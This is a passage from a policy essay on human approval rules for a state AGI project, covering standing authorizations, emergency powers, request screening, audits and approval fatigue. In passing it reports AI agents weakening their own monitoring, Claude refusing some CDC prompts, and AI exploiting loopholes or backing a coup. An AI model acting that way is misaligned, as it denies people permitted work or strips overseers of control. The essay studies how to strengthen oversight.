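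An order drafted for Trump in December 2020 shows why this secrecy matters. *Presidential Findings to Preserve Collect and Analyze National Security Information* (2020) would have directed the secretary of defense to seize voting machines, and it cited NSPM-13 among its legal authorities. Trump never signed it, and it also cited several other laws. But a delegation for urgent hacking has no obvious connection to seizing voting machines, and the public couldn't read the memorandum to refute the claim. Some details of an AGI's defences will have to stay secret, but its standing authorizations should at least be available to approvers outside the leader's control.

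The Biden administration later negotiated a change to NSPM-13 that would have given the State Department more say in whether to warn a country before American hackers enter computers there. The president hadn't signed the agreement when CyberScoop's *State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops* reported it in May 2022. By December 2025 the second Trump administration was also planning to re-examine NSPM-13, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025). No revised version appears to be public.

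The newest policy returns to case-by-case approval, but only for private companies. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), an August memorandum, lets vetted American companies hack foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. One director from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security must review every proposed operation and approve it in writing. They can't approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or one that would amount to a use of force under international law. A company must stop and report if it finds it has exceeded the approved limits, for example by hitting a computer in the United States.

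An AGI project could copy the stop-and-report rule almost word for word, but the rest needs more caution. Each director approves operations by their own department after "coordination" with the other, who may not have a veto, and both answer to the president. The memorandum also treats a foreign group as independent of any government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. The permission therefore applies in doubtful cases, so a company could attack a foreign state's hackers by mistake.

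The directors approve operations in "packages", and the public text doesn't limit how much one package can contain. If a package can contain a month of automated hacking, approving each one is close to granting a standing authorization. A rule that requires consent for each action has to define "action", perhaps as one target and one intended effect.

### Drone strikes and relabelled battlefields

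The Obama administration also reviewed drone strikes case by case. Under a policy from May 2013, senior officials from several agencies considered each person nominated for a strike outside "areas of active hostilities". They needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not hurt civilians. If the officials disagreed, or the target was American, the president decided.

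This was possible because there were few strikes. The government counted 473 outside war zones from 2009 to 2015, or about 68 a year. An AGI working at the pace in the earlier example would take that many steps in less than a minute.

The review also depended on where the government thought it was fighting a war. In early 2017 the Trump administration declared parts of Yemen and Somalia areas of active hostilities, which exempted strikes there from the 2013 rules without changing the rules themselves. Later that year it replaced the rules with plans for whole countries, under which commanders could order individual strikes without White House review. President Biden brought back White House approval in 2021 and made it a lasting policy in 2022. In early 2025 the Pentagon reportedly loosened the rules again.

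Each president could do this alone because the rules were never law. Some changes may have been sensible, since a commander near the target can know more than a committee in Washington. But a state AGI project shouldn't let the person who benefits from a looser rule also choose it. The approvers should have to agree before anyone replaces approval of each action with a standing authorization, or extends the area an authorization covers.

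### Eisenhower's instructions to commanders

In 1957 President Eisenhower gave advance approval for military commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him. Detailed instructions followed in 1959. The delegation had a good purpose, which was to make sure the United States could still respond after a Soviet strike on Washington.

The arrangement's weakness was that a broken communications link could remove the president from the decision. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a commander who faced a substantial Soviet attack and couldn't reach him might start a nuclear war.

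Advance instructions also went out of date. By 1968 the Soviet Union and China were open rivals, but the instructions called for a full nuclear response against both if the president was dead or missing after an attack, even if only one of them was responsible. President Johnson changed the instructions in October 1968.

Advance delegation may be reasonable for the narrow, urgent decisions that Harris and Harris would leave to cyber operators, but an AGI's powers should never grow because the approvers are out of contact. Otherwise, a leader who wanted more freedom could cut the approvers' phone lines. If the approvers don't respond, the AGI should keep only the powers they have already given it, and only until their approval expires.

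### Writing an authorization for a power grid

These cases suggest the terms that a standing authorization for an AGI would need. The sample below is for defending a national power grid against hackers.

| Term | Sample for the power grid |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find intruders in the grid's control systems and remove them |
| Systems | 40 control centres and 3,000 substations on a list, with their owners' consent |
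| Methods | Read security logs, block traffic, isolate infected computers, install tested repairs |
| Limits on amount | Isolate at most 30 substations at once; cut power to at most 5,000 homes in total |
| End date | 90 days after approval |
| Reporting | Immediate notice of any power cut; weekly list of all changes sent to the approvers |
| Changes that void it | A substantially more capable model; weaker monitoring; new people who can give instructions; withdrawal of an owner's consent; any broken limit |

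The limit on power cuts has to be a total for the 90 days. If it applied to each incident, an official could cut off 4,000 homes twenty times and black out 80,000 without asking anyone.

The end date balances the risk of an outdated authorization against the burden of renewing it. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that something important changes without anyone noticing, such as the end of the threat that justified the authorization. The chance that the authorization is out of date is then about 9% after three months, 31% after a year, and 97% after ten years. Renewing every 90 days means about four votes a year, which is a small burden for a system this important. The surveillance court's approvals under Section 702 last a year, which seems too long for an AGI that may change several times in that period.

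Some changes should void the authorization automatically. Software can detect a new model or an altered monitoring setting, so nobody would have to persuade an official to admit that the permission had ended.

The authorization also has to specify what happens when it expires. If the AGI switched off, the grid might be left undefended, and a leader could tell the approvers to renew or be responsible for a blackout. It would be safer for the AGI to stop making changes but keep monitoring the grid and warning human engineers, so the grid operator would have to keep enough engineers to run the grid themselves.

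Suppose that in the sixth week, hackers attack the grid from a server in another country. The AGI can block traffic from that server at once, because it would be using a listed method on a listed system. The energy minister then asks the AGI to break into the server and disable it. This serves the same purpose and might work better, but it falls outside the authorization, because the server isn't on the list and its owner hasn't consented.

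Obama's directive made the same distinction. It defined network defence as work on a computer with its owner's consent, and treated disabling a computer elsewhere as a separate kind of operation. Agencies were generally supposed to carry out such operations only if network defence or law enforcement would be insufficient or too slow. The grid's approvers could likewise ask the minister why blocking the traffic isn't enough. They would also need to know who owns the server, since it might belong to a hospital the hackers have broken into.

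A less dramatic request could be just as important. The minister might ask the AGI to search household electricity records for places where the hackers could be working. Those records would also reveal who is at home and when, and reading them isn't one of the methods listed in the authorization. If the authorization specified only a purpose, the minister could argue that it covered both requests.

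### Emergencies

People who want broad delegation argue that a committee would be too slow in an emergency. Gary Corn, a former top lawyer at Cyber Command, told CyberScoop that requiring case-by-case decisions from the White House means "you're basically undermining the objective of delegation". Mark Montgomery, a former Senate staffer who helped write the 2018 legislation, said decisions had come very slowly under the old system. AGI strengthens their argument, because an enemy's AI could do damage before anyone had read the first alert.

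Others think the military exaggerates how often it needs such speed. Christopher Painter, who was the top cyber official in Obama's State Department, told CyberScoop that people must respond at once to a "flaming ball of cyber death", but that the government can usually plan. Michael Daniel, Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, wanted reviews to become broader and more senior as operations became more destructive or more likely to offend another country. Daniel's approach seems right for an AGI, since it keeps routine defence fast and slows only the actions that could start a larger conflict.

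Genuine emergencies will still arise that no standing authorization covers. Approval can then come afterwards, as when the AGI reveals a name from surveillance data because a life is in danger. If the approvers refused, or didn't agree within six hours, the AGI would have to stop and reverse what it had done.

Obama's directive allowed emergency action without the president's prior approval if it was limited in scope, not intended to kill and unlikely to have significant consequences. Agencies had to report the action to the president as soon as feasible, but it didn't lapse without his approval. Requiring the action to end unless it was approved by a deadline would make the emergency power much harder to abuse. The deadline would also be far stricter than the 60 days presidents have under the War Powers Resolution.

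At the pace in the earlier example, an AGI could still take 30,000 steps in six hours. The emergency power therefore needs its own limits on how much the AGI can do, and should cover only actions that people can undo. The AGI could isolate a computer or freeze an account, but not wipe a foreign server. Some urgent defensive actions, such as shooting down a missile, can't be undone, so the approvers would have to authorize them in advance and in narrow terms.

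An official could also declare a new emergency every six hours. To prevent this, the rule could treat later emergencies with the same target or cause as one, so that a refusal or a missed deadline ended the power to act on all of them. Enough approvers would need to be on call at night, because otherwise a deadline meant to restrain the government would mostly hinder its response to night-time attacks.

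## Who decides whether a request is covered?

Every approval rule depends on a screening decision about whether a given request triggers it. Suppose a government needs three independent approvals for domestic surveillance, but the president alone decides what counts as surveillance. The president never has to persuade the other approvers, because he can label any request they might refuse "crowd safety." Government lawyers' narrow readings of "hostilities" weakened the 60-day limit on wars in the same way.

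A bad screening decision is also hard to notice, because the approvers may never hear of a request that someone wrongly decided needs no approval. If an approver refuses a request, by contrast, the official who wanted it will complain.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

For most of 2026, Anthropic and the US government have been fighting over who decides how the military may use AI. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024, under a policy that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of them but wanted assurances on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. The government rejected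 any restrictions, citing national security, Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI had changed surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that its competitors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave it three days to agree. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems, or he might invoke a law that could force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

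Anthropic's "veto" was only a policy written into a contract. The company had helped to write the categories of restricted use, but the Pentagon decided whether a request fell into one. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivering it. If an officer had asked Claude to analyse a whole city's phone records, the Pentagon would have decided whether this was mass surveillance, and Anthropic might never have found out.

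Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, claimed that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He based this on a December 2025 meeting where, by his account, the company's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy. Still, Michael's worry would be reasonable about any screener, because an officer under attack shouldn't have to phone someone to learn whether a rule applies.

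On August 27 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and set aside one of the designations. But on September 25 the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently. The law in the California case concerns an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the Washington judges read the other law to cover any person who might "manipulate" a product and so deny its function, even with good intentions. The majority thought Anthropic met this definition because it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. The courts also disagreed about the government's motive.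 The majority in Washington found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to do so (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings favouring the executive branch.

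The government has a good argument about democracy. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, says the officials most accountable to the public should set the terms of war, and that a supplier shouldn't keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

But this argument doesn't show that the Pentagon should be the only judge of its own limits. Congress writes the laws behind an "all lawful uses" limit, but in practice the Pentagon's own lawyers decide what is lawful before anyone acts, and nobody can challenge a secret programme they don't know about. A government that interprets its own limits can reinterpret them whenever they become inconvenient. Both objections are sound, which is a reason to give the final decision to someone who is neither the user nor the supplier.

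The screener will need protection, because one whom the government can punish for an unwelcome answer will soon stop giving one. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

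### A forecast for a demonstration

Suppose a state AGI project requires approval for any output about an identifiable person. Two weeks before a large demonstration in the capital, the interior ministry asks the AGI to forecast how many people will come, where they will gather and which groups are likely to turn violent. The AGI would use public posts, train bookings and old police reports. The ministry says it needs the forecast to decide where to put ambulances and police officers, which may well be true. The request names nobody, but one of the groups has only three members, so a warning about that group would identify them.

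The ministry could classify its own request in seconds, and it knows better than anyone what the forecast is for. But it also has the most to gain from deciding that no approval is needed, and would probably classify the request as crowd safety. Even without bad intentions, requesters are poor at screening their own requests, as the FBI's tens of thousands of mislabelled searches showed.

The project's lawyers would read the rule more carefully. They might notice the small group and suggest leaving out its name. But they work for the government, and a leader who dislikes one lawyer's answer can ask another.

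An automated classifier, a separate program that labels requests, is the only screener besides the AGI that could check every request, but it would raise many false alarms. Suppose 240 of the project's 24 million daily tasks need approval. A classifier that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest would find 228, miss 12 and flag about 24,000 tasks that don't need approval. If a panel spent ten minutes on each flagged task, the project would need about 500 panels working eight hours a day.

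A slower second check would reduce the load. If it kept 95% of the real cases and only 1% of the false alarms, about 457 requests would remain, which ten panels could handle. But the project would then miss 23 real cases a day.

Classifiers also lack context. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked with the government to make the model suit the agency's mission. With the demonstration, the classifier is more likely to miss the request, because it reads like event planning. Even if the classifier flagged the request, the ministry could reword it until it passed, so a flag should carry over to later versions of the same request.

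While working on a request, the AGI would learn facts that the request doesn't reveal. For example, it might discover that one group has three members, and stop to ask whether the request is covered. But the government controls its training, and a model can misjudge what it is allowed to do, as OpenAI's agents did when they weakened their own monitoring. The AGI should therefore refer a request to people whenever it doubts whether approval is required, but shouldn't be able to exempt a request just because it is confident that none is.

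A standing panel appointed by several parties could ask the ministry whether the forecast will name groups and who will receive it. The panel might decide that the crowd numbers need no approval but the list of groups does. The ministry could then have its ambulance plan the same day. The panel's weakness is that it depends on the ministry for most of its facts.

Another option is to let any single approver send a request to a vote of all the approvers. Suppose there are five, and each has a 40% chance of noticing the problem with the forecast. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The chance that a majority notices is only 32%.

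The disadvantage is more unnecessary votes. If each of the five approvers independently has a 5% chance of wrongly calling in a harmless request, about 23% of the harmless requests they look at would go to a vote. An approver from the opposition might also call in everything to embarrass the government. The project could let the other four release a request if they all agree, so that a lone objector could delay it but not block it. These rules don't help if all five approvers read the same misleading summary.

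A court would be the hardest screener to intimidate. But courts usually act only when someone brings a case, and people outside the ministry may not know about the forecast. Courts are also slow. Anthropic won its first court order about three weeks after the designation and its full ruling after almost six months, and by then the demonstration would be long over.

Judges may hesitate to overrule the military too. In April the appeals court refused to block the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk while the case continued, partly because it was wary of "judicial management" of military AI during a war (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). In May two of the judges questioned whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth at all (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk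 Label*).

| Screener | Independence | Speed | Access to facts | Resistance to pressure | Likely decision on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | None | Seconds | Knows the purpose | None | No approval needed |
| Project's lawyers | Low | Hours | Good | Low | No approval needed, perhaps after edits |
| Automated classifier | Depends on who trains it | Instant | Wording only | Good, unless someone retrains it | Misses the problem |
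| The AGI | Depends on who trains it | Instant | Best once work starts | Good, unless someone retrains it | Pauses when it finds the small group |
| Standing panel | High, if several parties appoint it | Hours or days | Mostly from the requester | Moderate | Approval for the list of groups only |
| Any single approver | High for at least one | Minutes or hours | Same as the panel | High, since a leader must win over all of them | Sends it to a vote |
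| Court | High | Weeks or months | Good once a case starts | High | Rules after the demonstration |

A project could combine most of these. The classifier and the AGI would check every request, any approver could call one in for review, the panel would settle disputes, and a court would hear appeals. Any of them could decide that a request needs approval, but once a request had been flagged, only the panel or the court could exempt it. Otherwise the ministry could avoid the approval requirement by getting an exemption from the most lenient screener.

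### How an AI should read an unclear rule

An AI that screens requests needs a way to interpret unclear rules. Forethought considers three options and sees a danger in each.

The first is to infer what the rule's drafters meant and act on that. This could give the drafters far too much power, because they may have had intentions that nobody else could see in the text. If the interior ministry's lawyers drafted the surveillance rule, for instance, they could have privately meant it to exempt everything the ministry does.

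Alternatively, the AI could predict how an official committee would rule. People treat courts in a similar way, but Forethought points out that their deference has limits. If a supreme court baselessly claimed the powers of the legislature and the executive, the army would be unlikely to support it. Widely used AI systems that deferred completely to a committee might support such a claim, and the committee could then stage a coup. Forethought thinks it is more promising for the AI to predict what the members would say if they were in their right minds and acting in good faith, though it admits that this standard is less well defined.

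The last approach is to let the AI decide how the text can reasonably be read. Someone could then find an unanticipated loophole. The demonstration forecast may be an example, since a group of three isn't literally "an identifiable person". Developers could train the AI to reject unreasonable loopholes, but Forethought expects these judgements to become difficult quickly.

These dangers are smaller if the AI only refers requests to people and never exempts a request. A project could then use all three readings and refer a request if any of them would require approval. A committee could abuse this arrangement to create needless reviews, but it couldn't use the AI to get a request past the other two readings.

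Forethought most firmly recommends searching for edge cases in advance, including absurd, unrealistic and controversial ones, with an extremely large amount of effort and computing power. Developers would test both the written rules and the models on these cases, and look for principles that fail catastrophically as rarely as possible.

For the surveillance rule, an AI could write thousands of versions of the demonstration request, varying the size of the group, the data and the recipients. The approvers would rule on the hardest ones before any minister needed an answer. They might find that they all want to review a warning about a group of three but not one about a group of 30,000, and add a minimum group size for exemption to the rule. A leader with an AGI could run the same search for cases the approvers had missed, so the testing would have to continue as long as the rule is in force.

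### Doubt, deadlock and wrong answers

If the screeners are unsure whether a request is covered, they should send it to the approvers. This is much less disruptive than refusing the request, because the approvers can still allow it. If the ministry's forecast is as harmless as the ministry claims, they can approve it the next morning.

If the panel ties, has too few members to vote, or misses its deadline, the request should require multi-party approval. Otherwise, a leader could exempt every doubtful request by leaving seats on the panel empty. Requests too urgent to wait would go through the narrow emergency power, with approval afterwards.

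Penalties for misclassifying a request should depend on whether the official was honest. If the ministry described the forecast accurately but misread the rule, the panel can correct the mistake. If it hid that the police wanted the names of organisers, a court should be able to punish the officials responsible. Severe penalties for honest mistakes would lead officials to protect themselves by sending every request to the panel.

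Punishment may not deter officials who expect the leader to protect them, and an American president can pardon federal crimes. So the project should also take away whatever anyone gained from the wrong classification. It could lock the forecast, make the police delete their copies and forbid arrests based on the list.

Officials should also have to give their reasons before the work starts. In the California case, the government explained its actions against Anthropic only in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. The AGI could refuse to begin a task until the screener had recorded why the task needed no approval.

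### Auditing the requests that nobody reviewed

Auditors should later check a sample of the requests that went ahead without approval, but a simple random sample would almost never include a missed case. In the earlier example, the two automated checks miss 23 real cases among 24 million tasks a day. If auditors read 1,000 of those tasks at random, they would have about a 0.1% chance of seeing any of the 23.

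The auditors would be much more likely to find missed cases by sampling the roughly 23,800 requests that the classifier flags each day and the second check dismisses. About 11 of the missed cases are among them. Reading 1,000 of these requests at random each day would give the auditors about a 38% chance of finding at least one missed case in a day, and a 96% chance within a week.

The screening did not flag the other 12. To find them, auditors could run a different developer's classifier over the same records and read the requests on which the two programs disagree. They could also secretly submit test requests that clearly need approval, worded as a careful official would word them. If the screening misses 20 of 100 test requests, the miss rate is probably much higher than the project assumed.

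The auditors shouldn't be the people who made the original decisions, or work for them. When the auditors find a mistake, the panel should reopen the request, add it to the collection of edge cases and look at similar requests from the same office. The auditors could also publish the number of mistakes for each ministry. If they report none for a year, the screening may be excellent or the audits may be poor, and more test requests would help show which.

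## How long should the list be?

Auditors can find screening mistakes, but even perfect screening doesn't help if the list names the wrong uses. A short list leaves out uses that turn out to be dangerous, but a long one may send approvers so many harmless requests that they stop reading carefully.

### Guide dogs and bears

Every list makes both mistakes to some extent. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer explains in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) that a rule generalizes about a class of cases to serve some purpose, and the class rarely matches the purpose exactly. A restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" rule turns away a well-behaved guide dog, so the rule is over-inclusive. The rule also doesn't exclude bears, so it is under-inclusive.

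A trigger for "retrieving data about a judge" has the same problem. It would require approval when a clerk looks up the address of a judge's office, but not when an official asks about the debts of a judge's daughter.

Schauer argues that letting people ignore a rule when it gives a silly result can lead to more mistakes than following it, because those people make mistakes too. If following the rule leads to six mistakes in a thousand cases and using judgement leads to ten, it is better to follow the rule, even though everyone can see the six mistakes. Schauer doesn't think following the rule is always better, because the result depends on who would be judging. In a state AGI project, it would often be an official who wants the request to go ahead, which is a good reason to stick to the list.

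If the list is too short, a single request that should have needed approval could do permanent damage. Forethought warns that people who seized power with AI might keep it indefinitely by having AI systems pursue their goals far into the future. A needless approval takes only some time and money, but thousands of them would tire the approvers and build pressure to scrap the whole rule.

### Ten dangerous requests in a million

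Suppose a project receives one million requests a day, of which ten are truly consequential. Its screening catches 99% of those ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

10 × 0.99 = 9.9 consequential requests flagged

999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 harmless requests flagged

The approvers would receive about 10,010 flagged requests a day, and only one in a thousand would be consequential. Among all requests, harmless ones outnumber consequential ones by 100,000 to one, so wrongly flagging even a small share of the harmless ones produces far more flags than the consequential ones do.

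| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | Consequential requests caught | Requests sent to approvers each day | Share that matter | Review time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 10,010 | 1 in 1,011 | 1,668 hours |
| 0.4% | 83% | 4,008 | 1 in 483 | 668 hours |
| 0.01% | 99% | 110 | 1 in 11 | 18 hours |

At a wrong-flag rate of 0.01%, approvers could manage the job and would find something important about ten times a day. Catching all ten consequential requests a day instead of 99% of them would add only one more catch every ten days, though that request might be the start of a coup.

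The middle row uses measured rates from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an automated check on the actions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The check wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. Because the second sample is so small, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The check's faster, more cautious first stage missed only 6.6% but wrongly flagged 8.5%, which would mean 85,000 false alarms a day in this example.

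Government requests would differ from programming commands, so these rates are only a rough guide. But they suggest that a wrong-flag rate of 0.01% is far lower than this kind of screening can achieve without missing many more dangerous requests. A project would also have to write narrower categories.

### When is a review worth its cost?

A simple rule is to require approval when:

p × C × s > R

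Here p is the chance that the request would cause serious harm, C is the severity of that harm, s is the chance that reviewers would stop it, and R is the burden of the review, including the delay.

Suppose the harm would cost $10 million, reviewers stop half of the dangerous requests they see, and each review costs $500. A review is then worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 1 in 10,000. About one in a thousand of the flagged requests in the first row of the table is dangerous, so reviewing them is well worth it. But if tired reviewers stop only one dangerous request in twenty, the reviews just break even.

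We can't sensibly put a price on a seizure of power, but if we set it at $10 trillion, the formula implies reviewing any use with more than a 1 in 10 billion chance of leading to one, which would include almost every use. The error comes from treating s as fixed, when each extra request takes reviewers' attention from the others.

Suppose approvers see 100 requests a day, of which ten are dangerous, and they stop five of the ten. A proposed category would add 900 requests a day, of which an average of 0.9 would be dangerous. If the extra work reduces the approvers' success rate from 50% to 40%, they will stop only four of the original ten and an average of 0.36 of the new ones. The longer list would then stop an average of 4.36 dangerous requests a day instead of five, even though each added review seems worthwhile by itself. A project should therefore apply the formula to the whole list,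 not only to each new category.

### Approving by habit

Attention seems to fall this way when people supervise AI agents. In manual mode, Claude Code needs the user's permission to run many commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

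An Anthropic experiment gives better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session, but only about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

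Anthropic was using these results to justify replacing the requests with its automated check, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. Trained approvers in a government might do much better than 13.6%. But low stakes don't easily explain why the testers got worse as they went on.

A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks turned off. Officials in a state project shouldn't be able to turn off the approval requirement, but they would probably demand that option if it interrupted them as often as permission checks interrupt users.

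Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some users may reject a plan because they want a different design, but the gap suggests that people think harder about a whole plan than about one more command. Approvers should probably review whole projects where they can, with strict limits on what their approval covers.

### Warnings and double-checks in hospitals

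Hospitals have dealt with similar problems for longer. Prescribing software warns doctors when two drugs may interact dangerously, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* found that between 2019 and 2021, doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 warnings about very severe interactions.

Pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, so many of these decisions may have been reasonable. One combination of two kinds of blood thinner produced almost half of the warnings. If one badly written category causes half of an AGI project's needless reviews, narrowing it would help far more than trimming the rest of the list.

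*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two possible causes of this fatigue. People may have too much to process, or they may stop noticing a warning they have seen many times. A limit on the total number of requests would help with overload, while a standing authorization for a common, well-understood task would spare approvers from seeing the same request every day.

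Adding a second reviewer helps less than simple arithmetic suggests. In the trial behind *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), 82 nurses prepared medicines in simulations that contained deliberate errors. A nurse working alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and two nurses checking separately caught 77.7%. If their mistakes had been independent, two nurses would have caught about 89%:

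1 − (1 − 0.663)² ≈ 0.89

The second check added about five minutes for each set of medicines. It helped experienced nurses but made no significant difference for those with less than five years' experience. Those nurses were also less careful when they were the first of two checkers than when they worked alone, probably because they relied on their colleague.

In practice, double-checks are rarely independent. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* reports that nurses may complete more than 90% of required double-checks, but only about 1% are fully independent. Usually the first nurse says or does something that tells the second what to expect, and such checks don't significantly reduce errors. Each approver in an AGI project should therefore read the original request, not a colleague's summary, and record a vote before seeing anyone else's.

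### Many rare categories, few common ones

The best argument for a long list is that its mistakes are easier to correct. If the list includes a harmless use, the approvers can allow it the next day and narrow the category later, but if it omits a dangerous one, the official who benefits may be able to block any later addition. A long list also needn't create much work, since a category such as sending the model's weights abroad might come up only twice a year.

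People who prefer a short list can argue that checks are more careful when there are fewer of them. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of Italian hospitals, reports that the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American nonprofit, recommends selective double-checks so that they don't become a ritual. The survey found that units detected more errors when staff double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs than when they double-checked every drug. This is weak evidence, since it's hard to tell from a survey whether staff caught more of the errors or made more of them. A short list is also easier for the public to remember, so people are more likely to notice when a leader breaks it.

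Both arguments make sense if we measure the list by how many approval requests it produces, not how many categories it contains. A project can handle dozens of categories that rarely apply, but only a few that apply every day. The categories that apply most often need the most precise definitions, because a small flaw in one of them could cause thousands of needless reviews.

### Tiers and catch-alls

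Flagged requests can need different responses. In this example, a project divides the 10,010 flagged requests into three tiers and logs everything else.

| Tier | What happens | Example | Requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | The task goes ahead, and auditors check a sample later | Starting the model on another secure machine | 989,990 |
| Notify | The task goes ahead, and approvers receive a notice | A study of the courts' budget | 9,908 |
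| Two approvals | The task waits for two approvers from different institutions | Revealing a name in surveillance data | 100 |
| Supermajority | The task waits for four of five approvers | Sending the weights to an ally | 2 |

If two people each spend ten minutes on every request in the third tier, and five people each spend an hour on every request in the highest tier, the reviews take about 43 hours of work a day. If five people each spent ten minutes on every flagged request, the reviews would take more than 8,300 hours a day.

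The saving is useful only if dangerous requests end up in the right tier. A notice doesn't help if the AGI can finish a cyberattack before anyone reads it. The project should assign tiers partly by whether people can undo the result. It should also let any approver pause a task in the notification tier and send it to a vote.

The tiers also have to look different to the people using them. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had prescribing software that blocked the most dangerous drug combinations, interrupted doctors about moderately dangerous ones and showed a notice without interrupting for the rest. In 2015 it switched to a system that interrupted doctors for all three and let them dismiss any warning with one click. Interruptions rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders, and doctors' acceptance of the moderate warnings fell from 29.3% to 7.5%.

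The hospital later turned off the least serious warnings, which halved the interruptions, but acceptance of the most serious warnings rose only from 9.1% to 12.7%. The new system also showed warnings later in the ordering process, so the loss of clear tiers may not explain the whole decline. Still, a project that starts with too many reviews may not regain its approvers' attention just by cutting the number later.

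A short list with a catch-all for large effects covers some uses that nobody foresaw, but a dishonest official could exhaust the approvers by submitting 200 borderline requests and putting the important one last. The project could limit how many requests each office has under review at once and make the others wait, without ever approving one because the queue is full. It could also test the approvers by adding fake dangerous requests to the queue. If they accept many of these, they need fewer requests or more colleagues.

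Emergency exceptions reduce the harm from delay, but only if officials can't invent new ones. Schauer imagines a police officer who needs a court order for electronic surveillance, except in emergencies involving national security or organized crime. Even if the officer had a good reason to act in a case that fits neither exception, Schauer would be reluctant to allow it, because adding an exception means revising the rule, which is someone else's job. An AGI project should likewise publish a complete list of its emergency exceptions and require officials who want another to ask the approvers to add it.

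### Who may shorten the list?

The approvers should review the list on fixed dates, perhaps once a year, because both the AGI and the ways people use it will change. If the approvers can't agree on a revision to an entry, it should stay in force. Otherwise, a leader could remove the whole list by preventing a vote.

A category may be worth keeping on the list even if its record is clean. Suppose audits find nothing dangerous among 1,000 requests in one category. The true rate of dangerous requests could still be as high as about three in 1,000. If each dangerous request would cause $10 million in harm and reviewers would stop half of them, each review could be worth up to $15,000, or thirty times its $500 cost.

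Shortening the list should require multi-party approval. So should less obvious changes with the same result, such as narrowing a definition, raising a threshold, moving a use to a lower tier or cutting the number of reviewers.

Removals could also take effect only after the next election. Forethought argues that even powerful leaders have good reason to support strong protections if they don't know who will hold power later. A delay would give them that uncertainty, since a president who removed a safeguard might be freeing a rival from it. The delay should apply only to removing or weakening a restriction, so that approvers could still quickly replace a badly written category with one that covers the same danger.

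If any approver can add a category but all of them must agree to remove one, the list will tend to grow until it is too long to manage. Five approvers who each add two categories a year would add 50 in five years, and any one of them could keep a useless category on the list forever. A better rule would let one approver's addition take effect immediately but lapse after 90 days unless a majority confirms it. Removing a confirmed category could then require four of the five approvers, including at least one from a rival party.
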